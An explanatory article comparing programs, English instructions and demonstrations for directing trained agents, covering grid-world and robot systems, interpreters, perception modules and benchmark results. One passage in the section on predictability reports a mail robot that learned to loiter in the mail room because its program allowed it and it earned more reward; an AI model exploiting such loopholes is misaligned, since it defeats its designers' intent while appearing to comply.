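# Directing Learned Agents with Programs Instead of Natural Language or Demonstrations

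## What does it mean to direct a learned agent with a program?

A learned agent is software, sometimes with a robot body, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. People mostly tell it which task to do in ordinary language ("clear the table") or by demonstration, which means recording someone doing the task and training the agent on the recording. Less commonly, they give the agent a program, which is an instruction with one defined meaning, written in a formal language using named steps, conditions and loops. Researchers began trying this in simulated mazes in the 1990s.

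Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function scores the result with a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent observes, and in most current systems it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

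### One task, three ways to ask for it

Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, built a small world that makes a convenient example. It is a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft, ten squares by ten, with wood, iron and gold lying about and sometimes a river running through. The agent can step up, down, left or right, mine whatever lies on its square, and build a bridge, which uses up one piece of wood. It cannot cross the river any other way. In the formal language that Sun and colleagues designed, a person who wants all the gold could write:

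```
def run():
    if is_there[River]:
        mine(Wood)
        build_bridge()
    while env[Gold] > 0:
        mine(Gold)
```

Here `mine(Wood)`, `build_bridge()` and `mine(Gold)` are subtasks, each of which names a series of low-level actions. For example, to carry out `mine(Gold)`, the agent has to find a square with gold, walk there and mine. `is_there[River]` and `env[Gold] > 0` are conditions, which are yes-or-no questions about the environment. The words `if` and `while` are control flow, the part of a program that determines which step runs next. Indentation shows which lines belong to an `if` or `while`. The last two lines are outside the `if`, so the agent should mine gold whether or not there is a river.

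A small language like this, with words for the objects and actions of one kind of environment, is called a domain-specific language, or DSL. Sun and colleagues define a program in this language as a function p that takes the history of states and returns the next subtask, g = p(s₁, …, sₜ). The policy then takes that subtask and the current state and returns an action. The function needs the whole history because the current map alone does not show how much of the program the agent has finished.

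In English, the same request might be "If there's a river, mine some wood and build a bridge, then mine gold until it's all gone." A strict reader could apply the river condition to the gold as well, and do nothing on a map without a river. "Some wood" also doesn't specify how much. Sun and colleagues ran into this kind of ambiguity when they asked annotators to translate programs into English. One annotator wrote an instruction to place an iron on a square "and repeat 4 times", followed by a conditional sale of gold, so the four repeats could apply to the placing or the selling.

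Most human listeners would guess right about the river, and speakers count on that. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 object-handling tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. People wrote an average of 9.1 words for single-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps, while the share of required steps they spelled out separately fell from 100% to 21%. Current robots are poor at inferring what an instruction leaves out. Xu and Wu tested vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a sentence to movements. The best model succeeded in 38% of runs when the command was fully explicit and in 22.8% when it stated only the speaker's goal.

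Leaving out details is still sensible when the speaker does not care about them, and Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, work out when it stops being an advantage. Let σ be the number of bits about the intended outcome that must be conveyed to get an acceptable result. An English description takes at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a narrow subject. A formal specification takes H + R bits however loose the task is, where H is the information in the complete outcome and R is the formal language's own redundancy. English is therefore longer once σ exceeds H + R − Δ. For "Generate a poem", σ is far below that threshold, while for reproducing a particular image it is at the top of its range. The result compares only length, so it leaves out the effort of learning the formal language.

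A demonstration of the river task would be a recording of one successful run, with the map at every step and a list of actions such as:

```
up, up, mine (wood), right, right, build bridge,
right, right, mine (gold), down, mine (gold), stop
```

This specifies every movement, which neither the program nor the sentence does, but it covers only one case. It doesn't show what to do on a map without a river, or whether the run ended because the gold had run out or because two pieces were enough. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes the same problem with a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. Many reward functions fit one recording, so a curved path could reflect a preference for staying near the person, avoiding the laptop, both, or moving in curves. The instruction "Stay away" is also ambiguous on its own, but the recording and the words together often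 make clear what the demonstrator meant.

The program also has gaps. It does not specify which tree to cut or which route to take. It does not handle a map without wood, and its loop never ends if a wall encloses the last piece of gold. It also requires a bridge whenever there is a river, even if the agent and all the gold are on the same bank. This instruction is unambiguous but wrong, and people do make such mistakes. Participants in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) often misstated their own rules for arranging objects when they used a formal language, and often left parts out when they used English. Inferring the rules from their demonstrations worked better than asking participants to state them.

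### Four places a program can occupy

Those few lines of code can do quite different jobs, depending on where they sit.

A program used as an instruction is given to an agent that has already been trained. A fixed, unlearned interpreter steps through the program, tracks progress and gives the policy one subtask at a time, as in Sun and colleagues' system. Editing a line changes the next run without retraining, as long as the policy has already learned the subtasks involved.

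A program can also be used during training to score the agent's actions rather than select them, either as a check on its behaviour or as the source of its reward. One common form is the reward machine, a set of stages with a rule for moving from each to the next. For the river task, it might advance when the agent holds wood, advance again when a bridge stands, and give a reward of 1 when no gold remains. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the agent first learns from a fixed dataset what the symbols refer to. It is then given only a formal specification of this kind and learns the task by interacting with the environment.

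A language model can also write the program as a plan. The person gives instructions in English or supplies a few demonstrations, and the model writes code that calls perception and movement functions, an approach called code-as-policy. *Encore* (2026) had AI agents write robot programs this way. On ten tasks whose description did not fully state the goal, the programs succeeded in 95 of 450 trials when the agents had seen three demonstrations, and in none when they had seen no demonstration. One of the agents reported that "the manipulation is solved; the target structure is not known." Writing in a formal language forces whoever writes the program to fill a gap in the request, but they still need a source for the missing information.

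Finally, the program can be the learned policy itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this line of work to a 2018 framework, programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which searches for a policy written in an environment-specific programming language. Here, a search procedure, rather than a person, would produce the river program or another program that earns a similar reward.

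A reader learns different things from the code depending on which of these jobs it does. An instruction shows what someone asked for, a reward machine shows what training rewarded, and a generated plan shows how a language model interpreted the person's request. Only a program that is itself the policy shows the rule that picks the agent's actions.

### Early history

The idea arose because reinforcement learning was very slow. In the late 1990s, Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* let a programmer write part of the behaviour and leave the rest to learning. Their hierarchical abstract machines have four kinds of internal state. An action state executes an action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, a stop state returns control, and a choice state leaves the next move for the agent to learn. A very simple machine could be "repeatedly choose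 right or down", which rules out every policy that goes up or left. In the river task, a machine could specify "get across, then mine" and let the agent learn whether to build a bridge or walk round.

Parr and Russell proved that learning under such a machine converges to the best policy the machine permits. They tried it on a maze of about 3,600 states, with a three-level machine that picked a hallway, moved along it and dealt with obstacles by backing off or following the wall. The agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that ordinary learning reached after 9,000,000. They attributed the speed-up to the knowledge the programmer had supplied. The guarantee covers only the policies the machine permits, and a badly written machine can exclude the best one.

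In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell made these machines more like an ordinary programming language by adding parameters, memory variables and ways to break off a routine. They tested the new language on a simulated robot that delivers mail, patrols a building, keeps its battery charged and cleans its camera lens. The job took 9 machines in the new language, compared with 63 in the old one. By 2002, in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they wrote the partial programs in what was essentially Lisp, a standard programming language, with some choices left unspecified.

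*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) reduces what a person has to write to a policy sketch, which is only a sequence of names. The sketch for getting gold is "get iron, get wood, use factory, use bridge." The learner receives no definition of any name and no reward until the whole task is done. It trains one small neural network for each name and reuses that network wherever the name appears, so the network for "get wood" has to work in every task that contains that step. In a crafting world much like the river-and-gold grid, these agents completed 89% of tasks, against 49% for the best alternative. Given sketches for two tasks held out of training, they completed 77%, while a single network that took in the whole sketch completed 1%. That gap is large, although two tasks make a small test. Sketches have no conditions or loops,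 however, so an agent with the gold sketch would go through the bridge steps even on a map with no river.

Programs for household activities came next, in *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018). Online workers described everyday activities as they would to a friend, then translated the descriptions into programs with an interface adapted from Scratch, a tool for teaching children to code. They might describe "watch TV" to a friend as "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa". The program has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch. The collection grew to 2,821 programs, with 11.6 steps on average and no branches. The workers were asked to include every step, but did not always do so. When other workers rated a sample of 100 programs, they judged that 64% were complete, 28% lacked minor steps and 8% lacked crucial ones, such as filling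 a glass before drinking from it. The characters that acted out the programs used hand-made animations and had full knowledge of the simulated home. VirtualHome instead used learning in a model that generated programs from text or video.

### Transparency, predictability and control

Advocates of programs tend to promise several things at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

Transparency means that a person can read what the agent was told to do. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the river program calls for a bridge only where there is a river. This transparency doesn't extend to the neural network that carries out `mine(Gold)`, and it decreases as the program grows. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns policies as programs, limits their depth to four because large programs are hard for people to understand, even though deeper ones can perform better. *DiPRL* (2026),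 which also learns policies as programs, leaves verifying that they improve interpretability to future work.

Predictability means that a person can foresee what the agent will do. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives the more exact sense used in robotics, which is whether someone who knows the task and the environment can anticipate the robot's motion. Legibility is a separate property, which is whether the motion reveals the goal to an onlooker. For example, an exaggerated swing toward one of two cups makes the target obvious sooner but is less predictable.

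A programmer may be able to foresee the order of an agent's subtasks but not how the agent should carry them out. For example, someone who knows there is a river can foresee that the agent must get wood, build a bridge and then reach the gold, but not which path it should take between them. Even a subtask's name can be misleading. Andre and Russell wrote a program for a mail robot, assuming that it would patrol four points until mail arrived. The program left the choice of route inside the navigation routine, `Nav`, to learning. Waiting in the mail room earned more reward, so the agents learned to use `Nav` to stay where they were, which the program allowed. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent loitering, the agents used `Nav` to travel again but earned less reward.

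Control means that a person can edit, limit or stop the agent's behaviour. This is narrower than the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives", which *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces. Editing is the easiest of these. For example, replacing `while env[Gold] > 0` with `loop(3)` changes the request to three pieces of gold. The DSL can also impose limits, because a program cannot request an action that the language has no word for. However, this does not restrict where the policy moves the agent during a permitted subtask.

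Stopping an agent takes more design. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, covers control points and safe transitions between states for systems over which a human or other outside overseer must be able to regain control. An interpreter has natural control points between subtasks. Stopping the agent in the middle of a subtask requires something like the aborts in Andre and Russell's language, which are conditions that stay in force while a routine runs, so that a low battery stops whatever the robot is doing. The river program has no such condition, so nothing in it would interrupt `mine(Gold)` once the agent had started.

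## How does an agent carry out a program it is given?

The Program Guided Agent, built by Sun and colleagues, has three parts, and several later systems are variations on its design. An interpreter reads the program and selects the next line, a perception module answers questions about the environment, and a policy carries out the subtasks. Only the perception module and the policy are neural networks. Sun and colleagues trained a part only if its input or output involves the environment, because it is hard to write rules for every situation an agent might see or every route it might need. The interpreter doesn't need training because the language already defines what `if` and `while` mean, and a network trained to interpret them could get them wrong.

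### The language and its interpreter

The language has five subtasks: `mine`, `goto`, `place`, `build_bridge` and `sell`. Most take arguments. For example, `place(Iron, 3, 5)` means putting a piece of iron on the square at (3, 5). Besides the two kinds of condition in the river program, a third kind tests what the agent is carrying, such as `agent[Iron] < 3`. Control flow also includes `elseif`, `else` and a `loop` that repeats a set number of times. The grammar has no variables, and programmers cannot define new subtasks.

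The control flow can stay the same in another environment, but someone who knows the new domain has to choose its conditions and subtasks. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing subtasks that match common sense, differ clearly from one another, and are large enough that a short program can describe a long task.

The interpreter begins by turning the program into a tree. Each line becomes a node, and the lines indented under it become its children. The river program from the previous section looks like this:

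```
run
├── if is_there[River]
│   ├── mine(Wood)
│   └── build_bridge()
└── while env[Gold] > 0
    └── mine(Gold)
```

The interpreter then walks through the tree, visiting each node before its children. When it reaches a subtask, it passes the subtask to the policy and waits. When it reaches a condition, it checks the condition with the perception module and runs or skips the lines under it depending on the result. After the last line of a `while` block, it returns to the condition and checks it again.

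The interpreter's position in the tree records how much of the program the agent has finished, so the policy doesn't have to track it. A twenty-line program gives the policy more chances to fail than a five-line one, but the extra length doesn't make each step harder.

### Learning to answer questions

The perception module is a function h = Φ(q, s), where q is the query, s is the current state and h is the answer. In the main experiments, the state is a stack of nine grids and a list of five numbers. Each grid marks where one kind of thing is, such as gold, river or wall. The numbers give the agent's coordinates and how much wood, iron and gold it is carrying.

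Sun and colleagues trained this module before the policy, using supervised learning: they gave it random states, queries and the correct answers. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss

L = −[h\* log h + (1 − h\*) log(1 − h)],

where h\* is 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and h is the probability the module gives to yes. If the correct answer is yes, a module that outputs 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that outputs 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. The training queries came only from the training programs, so the module had to generalise whenever a test program contained a new one.

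### Learning to carry out subtasks

The policy π(a | s, g) gives a probability for each of eight low-level actions, based on the state s and the current subtask, or goal, g. The interpreter encodes the goal as ten numbers. Five identify the type of subtask, three identify the resource, and two give coordinates. For example, `place(Iron, 3, 5)` becomes [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 5].

One network learns all the subtasks by trial and error, with a method called advantage actor-critic. As well as choosing actions, the network estimates V(s, g), the total reward it expects from the current state. Training compares this estimate with R, the reward that actually follows. The difference, A = R − V(s, g), is called the advantage, and it determines how the network's weights θ change:

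θ ← θ + αA∇log π(a | s, g),

where α sets the size of the change. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. Sun and colleagues also added a term that keeps the agent's actions varied, so that it continues to explore.

The reward is very sparse because the agent receives +1 for completing the whole program and nothing for completing a single subtask. On a map with a river and two pieces of gold, an untrained agent would have to complete four subtasks in a row by luck before it learned anything from the river program. In their work on policy sketches, Andreas and colleagues had dealt with this problem by ordering the training tasks from easy to hard. Sun and colleagues instead drew at random from a set of 4,000 programs averaging 4.6 lines. Some were short enough for an untrained agent to complete by chance. The policy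 learned subtasks from these and could then complete longer programs.

The way the goal enters the network also made a difference. The usual method is concatenation, which joins the goal's numbers to the numbers describing the state and leaves the network to work out how they relate. Sun and colleagues used modulation instead, a technique that other researchers had used for answering questions about images. A small goal network computes two sets of numbers, γ and β, and uses them to change the state features e, which are the policy network's internal description of the map:

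ê = γ·e + β.

A γ near zero switches a feature off, and a large one amplifies it. When the goal is `mine(Gold)`, for instance, the goal network can learn to suppress features that respond to iron.

Sun and colleagues trained three copies of each version and tested them on 500 new programs. The agent completed 88.6% of tasks with concatenation and 94.0% with modulation, so modulation removed almost half of the failures. On 500 harder programs, which were about twice as long and had more branches, it completed 85.2% with concatenation and 91.8% with modulation. The drop from 94.0% to 91.8% is far smaller than the drop in end-to-end models, which take in the whole instruction without an interpreter.

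These numbers come from favourable conditions. Every test map had enough resources for the agent to finish the program, so the tests did not include cases such as a river on a map without wood. The programs were also sampled at random from the grammar, rather than being instructions that someone wanted carried out.

### The river program, step by step

Suppose the map has a river, some wood on the agent's side, and two pieces of gold on the other side. If everything works, the interpreter goes through four perception queries and four subtasks:

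| Step | Line | Module | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `is_there[River]` | perception | yes |
| 2 | `mine(Wood)` | policy | the agent has one wood |
| 3 | `build_bridge()` | policy | a bridge stands and the wood is gone |
| 4 | `env[Gold] > 0` | perception | yes |
| 5 | `mine(Gold)` | policy | one gold remains |
| 6 | `env[Gold] > 0` | perception | yes |
| 7 | `mine(Gold)` | policy | no gold remains |
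| 8 | `env[Gold] > 0` | perception | no, so the program ends |

Suppose the perception module wrongly returns "no" at step 1. The interpreter skips the wood and bridge steps and goes straight to the gold step. The perception module correctly detects gold, and the policy receives `mine(Gold)` while the agent is on the wrong side of the river with no wood. The agent will probably wander along the bank until time runs out.

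The trace has only three entries: there is no river, there is gold, and `mine(Gold)` is unfinished. The first entry is false, so the fault is in the perception module. To an onlooker, the agent would seem bad at mining gold, but more practice at mining would be the wrong remedy. If the first entry had been correct and the agent had stalled at `build_bridge()`, the policy would need fixing.

A wrong answer at step 6 is harder to notice. If the perception module answers "no" while one piece of gold remains, the program ends normally and the task appears to be done (a false completion). The trace records the module's answer but not whether it was right, so someone has to check the map to find the error.

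False completions can also arise within a subtask, depending on how the interpreter decides that it is over. *ProTo* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the ending conditions that its system shares with the Program Guided Agent. `mine` ends when the agent has mined the item, `build_bridge` when it has built the bridge, and `goto` when it has reached the square. But `place` and `sell` end as soon as the policy outputs the corresponding action. Under these rules, an agent that puts iron on the wrong square would still move on to the next line.

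### Where the agent fails

Sun and colleagues identified the first subtask to fail in each failed run on the harder programs, then calculated how often each subtask was the first to fail as a share of the times it occurred. `goto` and `place` had the highest rates, especially when the target square was near the border of the map. These two also took the most steps when they succeeded. `mine`, `sell` and `build_bridge` were quicker and failed less often.

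This is probably because `mine(Gold)` accepts any piece of gold, while `goto` and `place` specify one exact square, and squares near the border tend to be further away. The analysis counts only subtasks, so it doesn't show how often a wrong perception answer made the agent take the wrong branch.

An agent may not need learning at all in this world. Zhao and colleagues wrote a conventional planner that reads the symbolic map, finds the shortest path with a standard search algorithm and produces correct runs. They note that the planner needs special code for cases such as crossing a river to reach gold, and that it cannot work from images.

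When Sun and colleagues retrained both of the Program Guided Agent's networks on colour images of the map instead of the symbolic grids, the agent completed 93.2% of the standard programs and 91.4% of the harder ones, almost the same as with the grids. This is better evidence that the learned parts work, although the images were simple because each kind of object is a block with its own fixed texture, so gold always looks the same.

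### One network instead of two

Zhao and colleagues replaced the separate perception module and policy with a single transformer, a neural network that uses attention to determine which pieces of information should influence each other. Their system, ProTo, keeps a table of hidden results with one row for each line of the program. At every time step, it updates the table using the words in the program, the results of earlier lines and the objects on the map. It then converts the row for the current line into a yes, a no or an action.

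The program's structure enters the network through a mask, a grid of numbers added to the attention scores before they become weights. Adding zero leaves a connection open, and adding minus infinity closes it. In the grid world, the mask lets each line attend only to itself and the line the agent executed just before it. Fixed rules still move the pointer from line to line, so Zhao and colleagues merged the two learned parts but did not change the interpreter's job.

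They compared ProTo with the Program Guided Agent in the same grid world. Some versions learned only from the final reward, while others also learned from the correct result at every step:

| Test programs | Program Guided Agent, final reward | ProTo, final reward | Program Guided Agent, every step | ProTo, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| More than 80 tokens | 86.1% | 91.2% | 92.1% | 94.4% |
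| More than four `if` or `while` tokens | 89.7% | 95.0% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

ProTo is better in every row. On the standard programs, though, more detailed training improved the older design nearly as much as changing the architecture did.

Zhao and colleagues also used ProTo to answer questions about photographs, with programs that select objects and check their properties. Five volunteers wrote 500 such programs for 500 pictures. ProTo answered 70.33% correctly, compared with 59.47% for the best earlier system of this type. On a standard set of image questions, removing the structural mask reduced its accuracy from 64.47% to 55.16%. The volunteers' programs add a useful test on human-written programs, but this language has no loops or branches, so the result doesn't show how well ProTo follows the control flow that people write.

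### Several agents at once

A sequential program can waste time when more than one agent is available. *E-MAPP* (Chang, Mu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding two keywords to the language: `parallel`, which lets several blocks of the program run at the same time, and `repeat`, which lets several agents carry out copies of the same block. The agents work in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where they chop vegetables, wash plates, serve dishes and put out fires.

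The interpreter now needs a set of pointers instead of one. When it reaches a `parallel` block, it puts a pointer in each branch, and the subtasks at those pointers are the ones currently allowed. If the agents complete any other subtask, the interpreter ends the program immediately.

The program doesn't specify who does what, so E-MAPP has an extra learned component that assigns subtasks to agents. It relies on estimates of whether an agent can do a subtask alone, whether it can do it with help, and how long it would take. For example, if the agent at the chopping board can't reach an onion, a second agent can pass it over. In training, the helper earns reward when its actions make the subtask possible for the other agent.

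On kitchen layouts the agents had not seen, E-MAPP completed 98.0% of easy tasks, 97.5% of medium ones and 56.3% of hard ones. A standard method for training teams, which was given no program, completed all of the easy tasks, 65.7% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. When the hard tasks were also new, E-MAPP completed 43.7% of them.

Agents running parallel programs took an average of 17.6 time steps on hard tasks, compared with 20.33 for sequential programs, which also had a lower completion rate of 48.8%. Removing the estimate of whether a subtask is possible with help reduced completion more, to 38.5%. Deciding which agent does what seems to matter at least as much as running subtasks in parallel.

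### Checking that a step is done

Later systems use the same arrangement in more complicated settings, and many of their changes concern how the agent determines when to move on. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses NetHack, a complex dungeon game. A person describes skills such as finding the stairs down or trading with shopkeepers, and a language model then writes code that defines when each skill can start and when it ends, along with the code that selects between skills. *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (2021) had already generated guiding programs automatically for a similar crafting world, with results close to those of handwritten ones.

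As in the Program Guided Agent, one network carries out all the skills in MaestroMotif, and part of its input indicates which skill is active. But each skill has its own reward, which a language model helps to design, so the network can learn from rewards before the whole task succeeds. The network still learns the skills together. Klissarov and colleagues explain that if one skill only becomes possible after another, training it in isolation would require learning the earlier skill too.

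Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*, divided the work similarly on a real two-armed robot that prepares a smoothie. Their program is a behaviour tree, whose inner nodes control the order of steps and whose leaves are actions or conditions. Ordinary software runs the tree. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, checks the conditions, and policies trained on human demonstrations carry out the actions.

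After each action, the vision-language model compares images from before and after and judges whether the step worked, for example whether the strawberry is in the blender. If it judges that the step failed, the robot tries again, up to three attempts in all, and then calls for staff. The Program Guided Agent has no equivalent. Suzuki and colleagues recommend reporting failure when the model is uncertain, because wrongly reporting failure wastes at most a few attempts, while a wrong report of success sends the robot on to the next step with nothing to stop it. They did not measure how often the model's judgements were right.

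Carrying out the actions was the main difficulty. In ten trials of each action, the best policies inserted a strawberry three times, and a banana and a kiwi six times each. They closed the lid seven times and worked the switch every time. A single policy trained on all these actions never closed the lid and turned the blender on only once. One network for all subtasks had been enough in the grid world, but Suzuki and colleagues think it would need many more demonstrations on this robot.

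*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; short for "Semantically Unified" and unrelated to Sun's work) checks the program before any policy learns from it. Its programs divide a task into stages, each with a list of conditions. To open a drawer, for example, the gripper has to line up with the handle, reach it, and then pull in the right direction. A monitor tests the conditions after every action and moves to the next stage only when all of them hold.

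Wang and colleagues have a language model draft the program and a planning controller try it in simulation. A separate test, fixed before the program was written, checks whether the task was really done, for example whether a drawer opened far enough. They accept a program only if at least one trial passes this test and no trial is a false completion. The program's conditions and stages then stay fixed while the policy trains, and the reward includes a penalty for false completions. The resulting controllers succeeded 82.03% of the time across nine tasks.

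Those controllers work in simulation, where the monitor can read the exact position of every object. For physical robots, Wang and colleagues trained camera-based policies on recordings of the controllers, and those policies receive only observations and actions. The program shapes what the robot learns, but it doesn't run on the robot or control when the robot moves from one stage to the next.

### Letting a language model move the pointer

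In all of these systems, fixed code handles control flow while a program runs. *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this instead. Its agent operates a phone by tapping, scrolling and typing. The programs have loops, branches and variables, but each step is written in ordinary language, such as an instruction to open a note and store its items as a list.

At each step, the agent's language model writes a few lines of code and runs them on the phone. It then checks the result and decides whether to go to the next step, repeat the current one, or jump to a different one. Tian and colleagues chose this design because a pop-up can cover the screen or an app can close unexpectedly, and a rigid script would carry on regardless.

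The program still helps the agent manage its memory. A long task produces more history than a language model can use well, and the program's structure shows which parts are safe to drop, such as finished rounds of a loop. On 19 long phone tasks, the agent succeeded 68.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% for an earlier agent that used the same language model but summarised each step instead. When the new agent did not drop history this way, its success rate fell to 39.5%.

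The drawback is that the program no longer has one defined meaning. In the river program, a "yes" to `is_there[River]` always leads to `mine(Wood)`. In AgentProg, the language model may skip a step that it judges unnecessary. A record of the run would show which step came next, but a reader has no fixed rule for predicting it.

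## Do programs work better than natural-language instructions?

The ambiguous instruction that an annotator wrote for Sun and colleagues begins with "Place an iron on (7,2) and repeat 4 times". The rest of the sentence tells the agent to sell a piece of gold if it has no more than nine pieces of iron. The original program was:

```
loop(5):
    place(Iron, 7, 2)
if agent[Iron] <= 9:
    sell(Gold)
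```

Someone who had only the English sentence could reasonably write a different program:

```
place(Iron, 7, 2)
loop(4):
    if agent[Iron] <= 9:
        sell(Gold)
```

The original places iron five times and sells gold at most once, while the other version places iron once and can sell gold four times. An agent that starts with five iron and four gold would end up with no iron and three gold after following the original, but four iron and no gold after following the other version. Some readers would also take "repeat 4 times" to mean four placements in total.

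English instructions can be ambiguous about scope, which is how much of an instruction a word like "repeat" or "if" applies to. Indentation settles this in a program, but English has nothing as reliable. All three of the ambiguous translations that Sun and colleagues print have this problem.

References can also be ambiguous. If an agent has just mined both iron and gold, "sell it to the merchant" doesn't make clear what to sell, or which merchant to visit when the map has several (there can be up to four). Speakers also leave conditions unstated. Some of the maps already have a bridge, and most people told "if there's a river, build a bridge" would not build a second one, but the river program would make the agent do so.

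### Testing both formats on the same tasks

The annotators translated all 5,000 of Sun and colleagues' training and test programs into English. They first read the definition of the programming language, and Sun and colleagues encouraged them to write colloquially rather than translate line by line. The translations averaged 28 words for the standard test and 61 for the harder one.

Sun and colleagues then trained end-to-end models, which map an instruction directly to actions. One was an LSTM, which reads the instruction one word or symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes, and another was a transformer. A third, the Tree-RNN, took only programs and combined their lines according to the indentation. The table compares the share of tasks these models completed with the share completed by the Program Guided Agent, which runs the program with an interpreter.

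| Instruction | Model | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| English | Transformer | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| Program | LSTM | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Program | Transformer | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Program | Tree-RNN | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Program | Program Guided Agent | 94.0% | 91.8% |

Changing only the format of the instructions from natural language to programs made little difference. With programs, the LSTM scored 1.8 points higher on the standard test and 6.4 points higher on the harder one. The transformer scored 3.1 points lower on the standard test and 2.7 points higher on the harder one. These differences are not much larger than the standard deviations Sun and colleagues report, which range from 1.2 to 4.9 points. Running the program with an interpreter helped much more. The Program Guided Agent, which does this, beat the best end-to-end model by 37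 points on the standard test and almost 50 on the harder one.

Ambiguity therefore explains little of the failure on English instructions. The networks that received programs had nothing ambiguous to read, yet they still failed about half of the standard tasks. They also had enough information about the map, because Sun and colleagues gave every end-to-end model the correct answers to all possible perception queries at every step, even during testing. The Program Guided Agent had to rely on its own perception module. The end-to-end models probably failed because they had to learn to keep track of their place in the instruction, which the interpreter does automatically.

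Format somewhat affected how well the models handled longer instructions. The transformer's score fell by 27% between the standard and harder tests with English instructions, and by 17% with programs.

The comparison has several limits. The English instructions were translated from programs, so they contain requests that few people would make unprompted, such as selling gold only if the agent has at most nine pieces of iron. Some translations are also wrong. In one printed example, an instruction to mine gold became an instruction to mine iron. Success was judged against the original program, so an agent that followed another valid reading of an ambiguous sentence would have been counted as failing.

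The networks were also tiny by current standards, with 0.5 to 2.6 million adjustable numbers, and none contained a pretrained language model. The models that read English started with ready-made numerical representations of individual words, but had to learn how sentences work from 4,000 instructions and a reward given only when the whole task was done.

Finally, Sun and colleagues did not test a system that translated the English into a program and then ran it. Their agent completed 94% of standard programs, so if a translator got only 60% of them right, the combined system would have completed about 56% of tasks, slightly more than either model that worked from English.

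### Can language models follow complicated English?

Language models are trained on far more English than those networks were, so they are a better test of whether prose can direct an agent. For *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe in English 426 functions that solve programming-contest problems. The descriptions average 662 words. A typical function has about 11 decision points, such as loops and conditions, nested about three deep. The river program has two, and they are not nested.

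The models had to work through each description on specific inputs, without seeing the function, writing code or using tools. For example, they might have to go through a list, update a total under certain conditions and start again when the total passes a limit. They had to give the right final answer and values for several counters, such as how many times a loop had run. A model succeeded on a description only if it got every test case right.

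GPT-5 did best, with 85.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 69.7% when it reasoned before answering and 43.9% when it did not. Most of the 21 models passed fewer than 60%, and GPT-4o passed only 20.7%. Scores fell as the logic became more complicated. GPT-5 scored 90.9% on the easiest third of the instructions and 74.1% on the hardest third.

Ambiguity was not the main cause of errors here either. Five computer scientists on the team compared the descriptions with the functions line by line and judged 97% of them complete and correct. The models' most common errors were running a loop the wrong number of times, taking the wrong branch, losing track of a value and misreading an instruction. Models also sometimes reached the right answer despite following the steps incorrectly. GPT-5 got all the final answers right for 93.4% of instructions, but got all the answers and all the counters right for only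 85.0%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. An ordinary Python interpreter would get everything right, because Zhang and colleagues produced the answer key by running the functions. But they did not give the models the code instead of the English, so their results don't show whether code is easier for a language model to follow.

### Does code-like text help without an interpreter?

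Code could still be useful as text if language models understand it better than prose. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested this by putting instructions in a model's training data instead of its prompt. They first trained the model on 100 made-up Python functions, with 30 worked examples of each. They then trained it on the code of 100 new functions without any examples. In this second stage, the training minimised

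L = −log p(s | c),

where s is the code and c is a phrase identifying the function. The model therefore practised only predicting the text of the code, never applying it.

In the test, the model had to apply the new functions to specific inputs without the code in its context. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, averaged 37% correct. Either training stage alone produced little or no ability to do this.

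Models learned the functions better from Python than from equivalent English written by GPT-4o, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that the English was more ambiguous and wordy, or that the models had learned to reason well about code from their earlier training, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Qwen3-14B learned about as much from the code of one function as from up to 100 worked examples. Both versions of the model had gone through the first training stage, so this saving depends on first teaching the model how code relates to behaviour. Examples can also mislead a model if they cover some cases much more than others. When Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of a cipher that mostly used a few letter shifts, it did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code made it more consistent, and combining the code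 with the examples worked best. But models were more reliable when the instruction was in the prompt than when they had to recall it from training.

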